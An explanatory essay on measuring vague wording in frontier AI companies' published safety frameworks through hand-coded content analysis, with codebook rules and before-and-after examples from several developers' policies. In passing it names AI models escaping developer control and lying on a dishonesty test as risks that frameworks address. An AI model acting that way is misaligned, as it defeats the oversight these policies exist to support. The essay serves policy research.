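# Measuring vagueness in small document sets with hand-coded content analysis

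## Why a few dozen documents need a different method

In hand-coded content analysis, people read a text in small pieces and sort each piece into defined categories under written rules to measure some property of the text. Researchers have long used it on newspapers, speeches and court opinions. It can measure vagueness, meaning wording that leaves unclear, over a range of cases, whether a promise applies or whether its author has kept it. The method suits small collections of documents, which contain too little text for word statistics to work well. The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers are one such collection.

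### What a framework is

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Its framework is its published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from those models, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

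Most of them centre on a conditional promise. The developer names a capability that would worry it, commits to testing its models for that capability, and states what it will do if a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists other elements that frameworks share, including conditions for halting deployment or development, a timetable for testing, and oversight from inside and outside the company.

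Two sentences show why the wording is worth measuring. Both come from the collection Zhu (2026) assembled for *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change between versions. In its first framework, from February 2025, Microsoft promises that "every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" of how the framework might need to improve. In version 2.0 of its framework, from October 2024, Anthropic says that if a model needs stronger safeguards and the company cannot put them in place at once, it "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

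Anyone with a calendar and access to the minutes could check whether Microsoft kept its promise. Anthropic's is harder to check because the reader has to decide whether three weeks is prompt and which level of risk is acceptable. The passage goes on to describe the interim measures that two named officers may approve, which helps with the question of acceptable risk but not with the meaning of "prompt". Microsoft's promise is clearer but not more demanding, since a company can be precise about something trivial.

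### Why the wording matters in law

A developer that broke its own framework mostly risked embarrassment until 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. If it doesn't comply with that framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

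SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not set the thresholds. The developer therefore writes the rules it will be held to, and it can reduce its legal risk by writing them vaguely. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that a company skipped a six-monthly meeting than that it failed to act "promptly". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that even what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

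The European Union has a similar arrangement in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework". The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act either by signing it or in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

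Other governments are copying the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine American and international schemes up to June 2026, found that all nine include a commitment to adopt a safety framework. The legal pressure has produced longer documents, but not always more exact ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI produced fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

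### How small the collection is

The twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreed to publish a framework. Twelve have done so, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When METR compiled it, six of the others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The table lists the twelve companies and the versions of each framework that Zhu found.

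| Developer | Title of first framework | Labelled versions | First | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 | Sep 2023 | Jul 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 5 | Feb 2025 | Jun 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 4 | May 2024 | Apr 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | Dec 2023 | Apr 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2 | Jun 2024 | Jul 2026 |
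| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 2 | Feb 2025 | Apr 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 1 | Jul 2024 | – |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 1 | Feb 2025 | – |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 1 | Feb 2025 | – |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 1 | Feb 2025 | – |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 1 | Feb 2025 | – |

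That makes 31 labelled versions. Zhu's collection has 43 framework files because it also includes three Korean-language texts from Naver and nine files that a developer replaced without changing the version label. Seven developers have two or more labelled versions. The documents are also short. Zhu counted 73 commitments in Anthropic's first version, 40 in Microsoft's and 33 in Google DeepMind's version 2.0. A commitment here is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

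Little has changed since Zhu fixed the coding rules on 3 September 2026. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 from July as the newest. In October, Anthropic removed a completed goal from its safety roadmap, a companion document, as its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records. OpenAI is the developer to watch, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The new version would be OpenAI's third.

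### Where measures built for company filings break down

Software can already score documents for empty or hedged language. Researchers in accounting and finance developed such scores for the annual reports of listed companies, which publish thousands of them every year, often tens of thousands of words long. The scores depend on the size of the collection in ways that are easy to miss, which makes it hard to use the same software on a few dozen frameworks.

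Boilerplate consists of stock phrases that carry little information about the company using them. Software finds it by checking which strings of words appear in many peer documents. If a four-word phrase counts as boilerplate once 30% of a company's peers use it, then with 3,000 peers, each company changes that share by only 0.03 percentage points. A developer with a framework has eleven peers, so each one changes the share by about 9 points. The share is 27% if three peers use the phrase and 36% if four do, so a single company can determine whether the phrase counts as boilerplate.

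Suppose the boilerplate score is the share of sentences that contain a stock phrase. The phrase occurs in 12 of the 200 sentences in developer A's framework, and those 12 contain no other stock phrase. Four of A's peers also use it. If one of them, developer B, deletes the phrase, the share of A's peers using it drops from 36% to 27%, and it stops counting as boilerplate. A's score then falls by six percentage points, even though A's text hasn't changed.

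Adding the older versions to enlarge the pool does not help. A phrase that only Anthropic uses, and that appears in all nine of its versions, would be in 9 of the 31 labelled texts, or 29%, so one company's house style would nearly count as an industry cliché.

Counting hedging words such as "may", "could" and "appropriate" avoids the need for peers, but it needs long texts. Suppose a framework of 5,000 words has 40 hedges, a rate of 8 per thousand. If hedges fell at random (a Poisson process), the count would be between about 28 and 52 in 95% of cases, or 5.5 to 10.5 per thousand. An annual report of 50,000 words with the same underlying rate would have about 400 hedges, and its rate would stay between 7.2 and 8.8. So two frameworks of 5,000 words with rates of 7 and 10 may differ only by chance. Real hedges also tend to cluster, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

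A worse problem, which longer texts would not fix, is that word counters misclassify sentences. Microsoft's sentence about the six-monthly discussion ends with the words "may need to be improved". A word counter records a hedge there, although the promise itself is firm. Anthropic's promise to "act promptly" contains no "may" or "could", so the same counter records no hedge, although "promptly" is vague. Some of these errors will cancel out in a comparison of thousands of filings, but in a comparison of twelve frameworks each one affects the result.

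The last obstacle is showing that a score measures anything. Researchers who study filings usually do this with regression, checking that companies with vaguer reports also have, say, less accurate analyst forecasts, after controlling for size and industry. With 3,000 companies, a correlation of 0.04 is enough to pass the conventional 5% significance test, but with twelve companies it must reach about 0.58. Adding five control variables to a regression on twelve companies leaves five degrees of freedom, which is very little information for estimating the noise.

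### Reading under written rules

In hand coding, the reader compares each passage with a rule rather than with what other companies have written, so developer A's score doesn't change when developer B edits its text. The reader can also see which word makes a sentence binding. Zhu's study, for example, follows the approach of Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, and borrows from a version that legal scholars adapted for judicial opinions. The study has four steps.

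1. The analyst chooses the texts, and writes down what to leave out and why. Zhu excluded model cards, the reports that developers issue with individual models, because they describe practice at a single point in time.
2. The analyst cuts the texts into coding units, the pieces that each receive one code. A unit can be a word, a commitment, a section or a whole document. Zhu used commitments, and cites Krippendorff's warning that this decision shapes a content analysis more than any other while being the least visible in its results.
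3. Coders assign a code to each unit under a codebook, the written rules that define a unit, list the codes and settle doubtful cases. Under Zhu's codebook, Microsoft's sentence is a commitment because the company is the grammatical subject and "will" is the verb. It goes into the governance category. "Will" puts it on the top rung of the obligation ladder, a ranking of verbs by binding force that runs down through "aim to" to "may". The later "may" describes the topic of the discussion, so it has no bearing on the rung.
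4. The analyst tests agreement. A second coder works through the same units without seeing the first coder's answers, and the analyst calculates how far the two sets of codes match.

The fourth step tests reliability, the degree to which coders working independently give the same codes to the same units. Validity is whether the codes capture what the analyst set out to measure. Suppose a codebook told coders to mark a commitment as vague whenever it contained the word "may". Two careful coders would agree on nearly every unit, but both would be wrong about Microsoft. High agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to follow. To show that they are the right rules, the analyst needs an argument about the concept or a comparison with other evidence.

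Low agreement also undermines validity. If two readers with the same codebook cannot agree on which commitments are vague, the score depends on who did the reading.

### The price of doing it by hand

Hand coding takes a lot of labour. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which meant 780 judgements, each with supporting quotations and a reason. Zhu's study has 710 coded rows. Language models can now do much of the reading. Zhu wrote the codebook, used a model for the first pass and decided the disputed cases, so the study is a hybrid rather than strict hand coding. Zhu cites earlier research showing that the accuracy of machine coding varies by task and still needs testing against human labels for each new concept, but concedes that no human other than Zhu coded the frameworks independently.

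The second drawback is that coding requires judgement, which a good codebook reduces but does not eliminate. When Zhu had the model code everything again three times, at least one of the runs disagreed with the existing codes on 249 of the 710 rows, about 35%. Some of these disagreements were about whether the developer had announced a change, rather than whether its wording was vague, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it shows that a written rule can still leave many close calls.

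Hand coding also does not increase the number of cases. Even if it produces a sound score for each of twelve developers, a regression on those scores will be as weak as before. There is even less data on change over time, because five of the twelve developers have published only one labelled version each, and nine of the 26 versions from the other seven are Anthropic's.

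## What counts as vague, and how to write rules for it

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, in which a competent speaker hesitates to say whether it applies. Lebanoff and Liu (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, give the example of a bright room. Dimming the light a little never seems to stop the room from being bright, yet enough small steps leave it dark. "Promptly" is vague in the same way. If a developer that responds within a day has acted promptly, so has one that takes an hour longer. A response after a year clearly isn't prompt, but no particular hour marks the point where a response stops being prompt.

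A commitment is vague if doubtful cases could plausibly arise. "Promptly" is vague because a developer could easily take two weeks to respond to a dangerous test result, and it is unclear whether that would be prompt. The rule has to be this narrow because nearly every word has some conceivable borderline case. Lawyers could argue over whether 183 days is "six months", or whether a slightly modified model is a new "model". If coders counted all of these cases, they would mark every commitment as vague.

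### What vagueness is not

A commitment can be weak, or hard to check, without being vague. The table has five made-up sentences in the style of a framework.

| Property | Sentence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | We will tell the government promptly if a model fails a safety test. | Whether two weeks is prompt |
| Ambiguity | We will test deployed models bimonthly. | Whether this means twice a month or every two months. Both readings are exact. |
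| Generality | An outside organisation will test each model before release. | Which organisation. Any would do, so a reader can still check the promise. |
| Discretion | The chief executive may release a model before testing is complete. | What the chief executive will decide. The power to decide is clear. |
| Omission | We will report our test results. | Who will get the results, and when |

A framework can also omit a whole topic, such as cyberattacks. The coder then has no sentence to code and can find the gap only by comparing the framework with a list of topics it ought to cover.

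The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a similar distinction in 1994, separating vagueness from ambiguity and from contestability (cited in Liu, Fella and Liao, 2018, *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks*). A word is contestable when people disagree about what standard it ought to stand for. "Acceptable risk" is both vague and contestable. Even if everyone agreed on the exact odds of a catastrophe, they could still disagree about whether those odds were acceptable.

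A coder who lumps all these properties together can get misleading totals. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments, of which 10 (25%) are vague. The developer then deletes five of the vague ones without replacing them. The vague share falls to 5 out of 35, or 14%, so the framework looks clearer even though it commits the developer to less. Recording omissions separately would show that the commitments were removed, not clarified.

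*Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (Shvartzshnaider, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2018) compared Facebook's privacy policy before and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data. It checked whether each statement about a transfer of information specified the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions. The old policy had 42 such statements and the new one had 72. The share missing at least one element rose from 45% to 68%, while the share with a vague term stayed the same, at more than half. Measuring only the share with vague terms would therefore have missed the increase in incomplete statements.

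Shvartzshnaider and colleagues also found statements that contained too much. One sentence in the new policy covered 40 types of information. When a statement has several senders, many types of information and several conditions, a reader can't tell which combinations occur. A promise in a framework to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks "through automated tests, expert probing and outside review" would have the same fault, because every risk might get all three kinds of test or each might get only one. A coder who looked only for vague words would miss this ambiguity.

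Vagueness is harder to distinguish from discretion, because phrases such as "as appropriate" can express either. One workable rule is to check whether the wording leaves the choice to someone. If it does, as in "where the chief executive considers it appropriate", the coder records discretion. If it only sets a standard, as in "appropriate safeguards", the coder records vagueness. The phrase "if deemed necessary" should get both codes, because it leaves the choice to someone without saying who.

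### How researchers measured vagueness in privacy policies

The fullest precedent for coding vagueness comes from research on privacy policies, which are like frameworks in that a company writes promises that others will hold it to. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) classifies vague terms based on a content analysis of 15 policies.

Experts identified 40 terms, which Liu and colleagues list in full. Nine leave a condition open, such as "as needed" and "from time to time". Twelve are generalisations, such as "usually" and "primarily". Eight express possibility or likelihood, such as "may" and "possibly", and eleven leave a quantity open, such as "some" and "various". Bhatia and colleagues' terminology differs a little from the table above. They use "ambiguity" as the broad term for missing information, double meanings and vagueness.

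A list of terms doesn't show which ones are worse. To rank them, Bhatia and colleagues ran a paired comparison experiment, in which people see two versions of a statement and choose between them. They then analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning many such choices into a scale. It gives every phrase a score. If phrase A has score a and phrase B has score b, the probability that a reader picks A as the vaguer one is

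e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Phrases with equal scores each win half the time. A phrase that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88% of the time. The analyst looks for the scores that best fit the choices people made. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so the scale has no natural zero and no point at which a phrase becomes "vague".

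Bhatia and colleagues ranked terms both alone and in combination, because policies often use several together. For example, "We may collect some information as needed" leaves open whether the company will collect information, how much, and under what conditions. In surveys that varied the wording of short scenarios, they also found that people became less willing to share personal information as the wording became vaguer. This link to people's willingness to share is useful evidence that the classification is valid. But it concerns how vague a statement seems to an ordinary reader, which isn't quite the same as whether an auditor could establish that a company had broken it.

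The same four researchers then moved from phrases to whole documents. In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016), Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues developed a method for scoring how vague policies are relative to each other and applied it with language-processing software. They compared the scores with two benchmarks to test whether disclosures required by government are less ambiguous than those produced by the market. The question also matters for frameworks, which California now requires.

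### Why a word list is not a codebook

Searching the frameworks for the 40 terms would repeat the word counter's mistakes with the Microsoft and Anthropic sentences. Even in privacy policies, a listed term is a poor sign that a sentence is vague. Lebanoff and Liu later took about 4,500 sentences containing at least one of the terms from 100 privacy policies. Five crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). Only 22% of the sentences averaged 3 or more, and 27% averaged below 2, which Lebanoff and Liu classed as clear.

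This is partly because words have more than one use. Lebanoff and Liu give the example "Users may post to our website", where "may" grants permission rather than expressing uncertainty. In frameworks, "may" often grants permission to the company itself. For example, Anthropic's "The CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer may approve the use of interim measures" gives the company a power, which a coder should record as discretion.

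The list also misses many vague terms. The crowd workers marked 1,124 different terms as vague, including "reasonable", "periodically" and "similar". Liu and colleagues point out that a complete list would make finding vague text trivial, but language may be too rich for such a list to be possible. A few entries are odd choices for other purposes. For example, the list includes "everyone", although a promise to train everyone in a company is easy to check.

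Asking readers for an overall impression doesn't solve the problem either. At least three of Lebanoff and Liu's five workers gave the same rating on only 47% of sentences. To rate a whole sentence from 1 to 5, a reader must decide how much a loose deadline matters compared with an unnamed decision-maker, and people will weigh them differently. Asking about each separately gives coders less to disagree about. In *VASH*, a newer method for scoring privacy policies, Zhou, Yu and colleagues also say existing methods struggle with fine differences between vague terms.

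Political scientists who check whether parties keep their election promises usually count a statement as a pledge only if someone could later establish whether the party had done what it said. "We will build 10,000 homes by 2030" passes this test, whereas "we will stand up for families" fails. They drop the statements that fail. Researchers studying vagueness can use the same test, but they have to keep those statements because they are trying to count them. The coder imagines that the developer has broken the commitment and asks what evidence would prove it. If no realistic evidence would, something in the commitment is vague or missing.

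### Six questions for each commitment

The next step is to identify which part of the commitment is vague. Zhu's codebook, designed for comparing versions of a framework, treats a change as material if it alters scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength of obligation, scope of disclosure, or consequence. With small adjustments, the same list works for a single version. Disclosure can go under scope, and timing needs its own category, because a promise can be exact about everything except when the company will act.

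That leaves six things to record. The coder ranks binding force on the obligation ladder and, for each of the other five, records whether the wording is exact, vague or absent. The examples all come from frameworks in Zhu's collection.

| Question | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger or threshold: what sets off the duty? | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | "major performance improvements" |
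| Actor: who acts or decides? | "The CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer" | "appropriate governance function" |
| Deadline: by when, or how often? | "Every six months" | "promptly" |
| Scope: what does the duty cover? | "threat modeling and risk assessment results" | "broadly scoped" testing |
| Consequence: what must follow? | "delete model weights" | "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |

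Microsoft's original promise to discuss its framework every six months and Anthropic's promise to "act promptly" when it can't put the required safeguards in place are both at the top of the obligation ladder. Microsoft's promise has an exact deadline and scope but specifies no consequence, because nothing has to follow from the discussion. Anthropic's has a fairly exact trigger and names the officers who can approve interim measures, but its deadline and consequence are vague. An overall rating would hide these differences.

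Some questions won't apply to every commitment. A promise to publish a report every January needs no other trigger, so a coder who recorded the trigger as absent would penalise a simple, clear commitment. The codebook therefore needs a "not applicable" code, with examples of when to use it.

Coders also need a rule about context. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "notably more performant" and defines it in the parenthesis that follows as a fourfold or greater increase in Effective Compute, Anthropic's measure of how much effort went into training a model. Without that definition, the phrase would look vague. Researchers who build vagueness detectors for privacy policies call this false vagueness. A coder should search the whole framework for a definition before marking a term as vague, and note where the definition is. If the definition relies on a vague term, the commitment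 is still vague.

### Rules for verbs

The obligation ladder in Zhu's codebook has four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and present-tense statements of practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Zhu bases the ladder on the distinction between mandatory and permissive words from Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's handbook of legal interpretation. The ladder ranks sentences by how strongly they bind the company, not by how vague they are. In 2024, Naver wrote that "our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly". The interval is exact, but "our goal is to" belongs with "aim to" on the second rung. Anthropic's "will act promptly" has a firm verb but a vague deadline. A codebook that merged force and vagueness into one score could give the two sentences the same mark for opposite reasons.

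Sentences often mix rungs. "We will consider pausing training" contains "will", but the company has only promised to think about it. A sensible rule is to code the verb closest to the action that matters. Here that verb is "consider", which is on the third rung. Negatives also need a rule. "Staff may not deploy the model without approval" belongs on the top rung despite the "may" because it is a prohibition. "Advanced models may help attackers" doesn't belong on the ladder because it describes a risk and makes no commitment.

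The present tense is more debatable. Under Zhu's codebook, the sentence "We test every model before release" in a framework counts as a full-strength commitment, on the reasoning that policy documents commonly use the present tense for standing practices. "We tested our latest model in March" does not count, because it reports a single event.

A codebook that excluded present-tense sentences would miss many of the practices a framework exists to set out, and would let a developer avoid scrutiny by dropping the word "will". A company could object that it was only describing what it currently does. The objection has some merit, particularly if the company uses "we commit to" elsewhere in the same framework and so seems to mark its promises deliberately. The rule also gives descriptive sentences the highest mark for binding force, so analysts can flag the present-tense rows and check whether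 the results change without them.

### Rules for lists

A similar convention applies to lists. Suppose a developer promises to test for "serious risks, including biological, chemical and cyber risks", and the next version leaves out "cyber". Under Zhu's codebook, a list after "including" defines the scope of the commitment, so the deletion narrows it. If the original had said "for example" instead of "including", the list would only illustrate the commitment, and dropping "cyber" would not change the duty to test for serious risks. "Such as" and "e.g." work like "for example".

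The legal reasoning is that "including" introduces an incomplete list but guarantees everything on it. This is consistent, perhaps surprisingly, with the privacy researchers' decision to count "including but not limited to" as vague, because the list sets an exact minimum but no upper limit. A company that promises to test for risks "including" cyberattacks must test for cyberattacks, but it is unclear what else it must test for.

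The rule treats items after "including" as guaranteed and items after "such as" as examples, which can be deleted without counting as a material change. People who draft corporate documents don't always choose between the two phrases so carefully. The rule is a convention, and its main merit is that two coders will apply it in the same way. A developer could exploit it by replacing "including" with "such as" in one version, which looks like a change of style, and deleting half the list in the next. To prevent this, the codebook should count the switch itself as a weakening.

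### Would the verbs be enough?

Zhu considered coding only the verbs but rejected the idea because most of the material changes in the frameworks were in scope, actor or consequence, which a coder who looked only at verbs would miss. Verb-only coding would save a lot of work, since the ladder is short, its rungs are easy to recognise, and coders would probably agree on most sentences.

In the 2026 version of its framework, for example, Microsoft changed the interval for discussing the framework from "every six months" to "at least every twelve months" and kept the verb "will". The ladder shows no change, although the company now has to hold the discussion only half as often. The deadline is weaker but no vaguer, since a reader can check a twelve-month interval as easily as a six-month one. A codebook therefore needs to record the content of an exact term as well as the fact that it is exact.

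### Four passages, before and after

Zhu gives many examples of commitments that changed between successive versions of a framework, and four of them are especially good tests of the rules.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which a model reached if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the number and the dates, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu coded this as a weakened threshold.

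Unlike an item in a list, "2x" showed readers roughly how much acceleration was substantial. Without it, "substantial" could mean 20% or a factor of five. The list rule seems to imply that deleting the number doesn't matter, because "e.g." introduces an illustration. The codebook should have an explicit exception to that rule: a number that shows how to apply a vague word is part of the threshold, even after "e.g.". Such a number is still weaker than Anthropic's "defined as 4x or more", which doesn't allow a different figure.

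The code would still apply without the exception, because the baseline also changed. "2020–2024 rates" specifies a period researchers could measure, while "historical rates" could mean the last five years or the last fifty.

Zhu's coding note doesn't mention another change. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while Version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" in this way. On a literal reading, a model that could double the pace of research would cross the old threshold as soon as the company discovered the capability, but would cross the new one only after somebody had used it. The new wording is no vaguer, and may be easier to apply, since past use is simpler to establish than potential use. But it delays when the company's duties begin, and that delay may matter more than the missing number.

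The passage also shows a gap in Zhu's rules about what to code. The codebook counts a sentence as a commitment only if its grammatical subject is the company or someone at the company, and it excludes definitions. DeepMind's threshold is a definition with no such subject, but Zhu was right to code it, because the promises that depend on the threshold mean little without it. A codebook should include an explicit rule that coders treat a definition as part of the commitments that use it.

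A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An early version of one framework included the sentence "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to break the model's safeguards. In the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The change from "will" to "may" is a drop from the top of the ladder to the third rung, so the ladder works well here.

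The later wording drops the method, so red-teaming no longer has to feed into the safety case. It also adds a condition that only the company can judge. Neither wording identifies who updates the safety case or who decides that an update is necessary. The two wordings differ clearly under the pledge researchers' test. An auditor who found a year of red-teaming results and an unchanged safety case would have good evidence of a broken promise under the early wording, but under the later one the company could answer that nobody had thought an update necessary.

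In another example, a company's framework had named three councils with a role in governance, and a later version referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Zhu coded the change as a weakening. When the councils are named, an outsider knows whose approval the framework requires and an auditor knows whose minutes to request. The new phrase might refer to the same three councils or to a single manager, and the company can decide which after the event.

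A coder should check how the earlier text introduced the councils. If it required those councils' approval, the actor has gone from exact to vague. If it referred to an appropriate body "such as" the councils, a strict application of the list rule would treat them as mere examples and the change as immaterial. That would be a poor result for the same reason as with DeepMind's number. The names show the reader what kind of body counts as appropriate, so the exception for numbers should cover names too.

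In December 2025, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether models lie, and it planned to add thresholds on other tests. In June 2026, it replaced this numerical criterion with a general statement that "xAI applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk", including a margin of security. Both versions use the present tense, so both are at the top of the ladder, and a coder who looked only at verbs would record no change.

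However, the new text drops the exact threshold and gives only criteria, so an outsider can no longer run the test and compare the result with a figure. Zhu coded the change as a weakening.

The verdict could arguably be more mixed. The old criterion was exact but lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. It also covered only one kind of behaviour, while the new sentence applies to every risk that xAI identifies. Under Zhu's rule, a commitment that gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened but is also flagged as mixed. The xAI passage has no such flag, though its wider scope arguably justifies one. A study of vagueness can set this question aside, because the trigger has clearly become less exact whether or not the new policy turns out to be stricter.

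### When loose wording is sensible

Developers have reasons to leave some wording open. They don't know which tests will still be informative in two years, and an exact threshold can tie a company to a measure that is no longer useful. Companies defend vague privacy policies on similar grounds. Liu and colleagues, drawing on Bhatia and colleagues, explain that a policy has to cover every case and be accurate for all of a company's systems, and that lawyers who can't foresee the company's future needs tend to generalise. An exact commitment can also be a bad one, as xAI's 50% limit shows. If scorecards reward precision for its own sake, developers may set numbers that are easy to meet.

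Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but worry that it limits what outsiders can assess before the risks materialise. Outsiders may learn what a company considers appropriate only after the dangerous model exists.

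Uncertainty about the science also explains some kinds of loose wording much better than others. It is a good reason not to put a number on "substantially accelerating", but it doesn't prevent a company from naming who decides, setting a date for the decision or promising to publish the reasons. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A developer could write that its chief executive will decide within 14 days of a failed test whether to pause training, and will publish an explanation. This would leave the decision itself open while letting outsiders check everything else.

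OpenAI's framework shows that a company can reserve discretion in fairly clear terms. Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at one of the two highest risk levels without comparable safeguards. The kind of event that triggers this exception is reasonably clear, although "comparable" leaves some room for argument. The coder should record it as discretion with a stated trigger, even if the exception seems dangerous, and leave the question of whether it is wise to a separate assessment.

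The results for thresholds should also be reported separately from those for actors and deadlines. A company may leave most of its thresholds vague because it lacks a good way to measure the risk, but that technical uncertainty is a weak excuse for failing to specify who decides and by when.

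## Choosing the documents and the units to be coded

Before applying a codebook, an analyst has to decide which documents to read and how to divide them into units. Either decision can change a developer's vagueness score even if the developer hasn't changed any wording.

### Frameworks alone, or everything a developer publishes

For its 2024 ratings, SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' assessment, considered everything a company had made public, including research papers and model cards. In its later assessment, it read only the frameworks.

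Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to an ongoing practice, whereas a model card or a paper may only record what the company did once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. Finally, model cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

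Including model cards in the sample would especially distort a study of vagueness, because a company that had published many of them would look precise about its obligations when it had only described its past actions precisely.

With this narrower scope, a company with good internal practices but a thin framework will score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept this because they chose criteria that they think companies should document in public. A company may also fail to do what its framework promises. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A score based only on frameworks would reflect the promise but not the failure to keep it. That is a serious gap in a study of safety practice, but less so in a study of vagueness, since xAI's promise was clear enough for outsiders to see that the missing model card broke it.

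A sensible compromise is to code only the framework but extend the search for definitions to any document it refers to.

### When a developer has two frameworks

Some developers now have a second document that serves much the same purpose. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the requirements of California's SB 53. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, describing what it considers best practice even where that differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar document in May. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under the California law, that it and the older Preparedness Framework together describe the company's practices, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

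So the best-known frameworks from these two companies are not the ones they have designated for legal compliance. An analyst should start with the compliance documents to study what a Californian prosecutor could enforce, and with the voluntary policies to study the standard a company has set for itself. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, which is a good reason in a study of risk management but wouldn't be enough to justify the choice in a study of enforceability.

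The choice could easily affect the score, because OpenAI's compliance document is exact in some places and vague in others. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and that it implements "appropriate safety mitigations".

Commitments can also move from one document to the other. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a passage on auditing its security programme, which version 3.0 dropped. Zhu found the nearest counterpart in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that "security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed". A coder who reads only the policy will record an omission and miss the looser commitment in the framework. Zhu uses a separate code, "relocated", for such cases.

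The choice of documents also depends on their dates. Zhu did not use OpenAI's compliance document to explain what was missing from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI published the document thirteen months after the framework. The timing is less clear for Anthropic. Version 3.0 of its policy came out in February 2026, but the only text of the compliance framework that Zhu could obtain was from July.

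The best solution is to report two scores, one for the main framework and one for the framework and its companions together. In the combined score, a commitment that appears in more than one document should count once.

Anthropic's safety roadmap, another companion, raises a different problem because the company moves goals to an archive page once it has completed or significantly changed them. The goal it removed in October 2026 had a deadline of 1 January 2027 and a clear test of success. Anthropic had to build an internal method at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic says it finished early. Removing such an exact goal raises the share of remaining goals that are vague, so keeping a promise would worsen the company's score. A coder should mark the goal as completed, not deleted, and note the date they read the page.

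### Drafts, translations and replaced files

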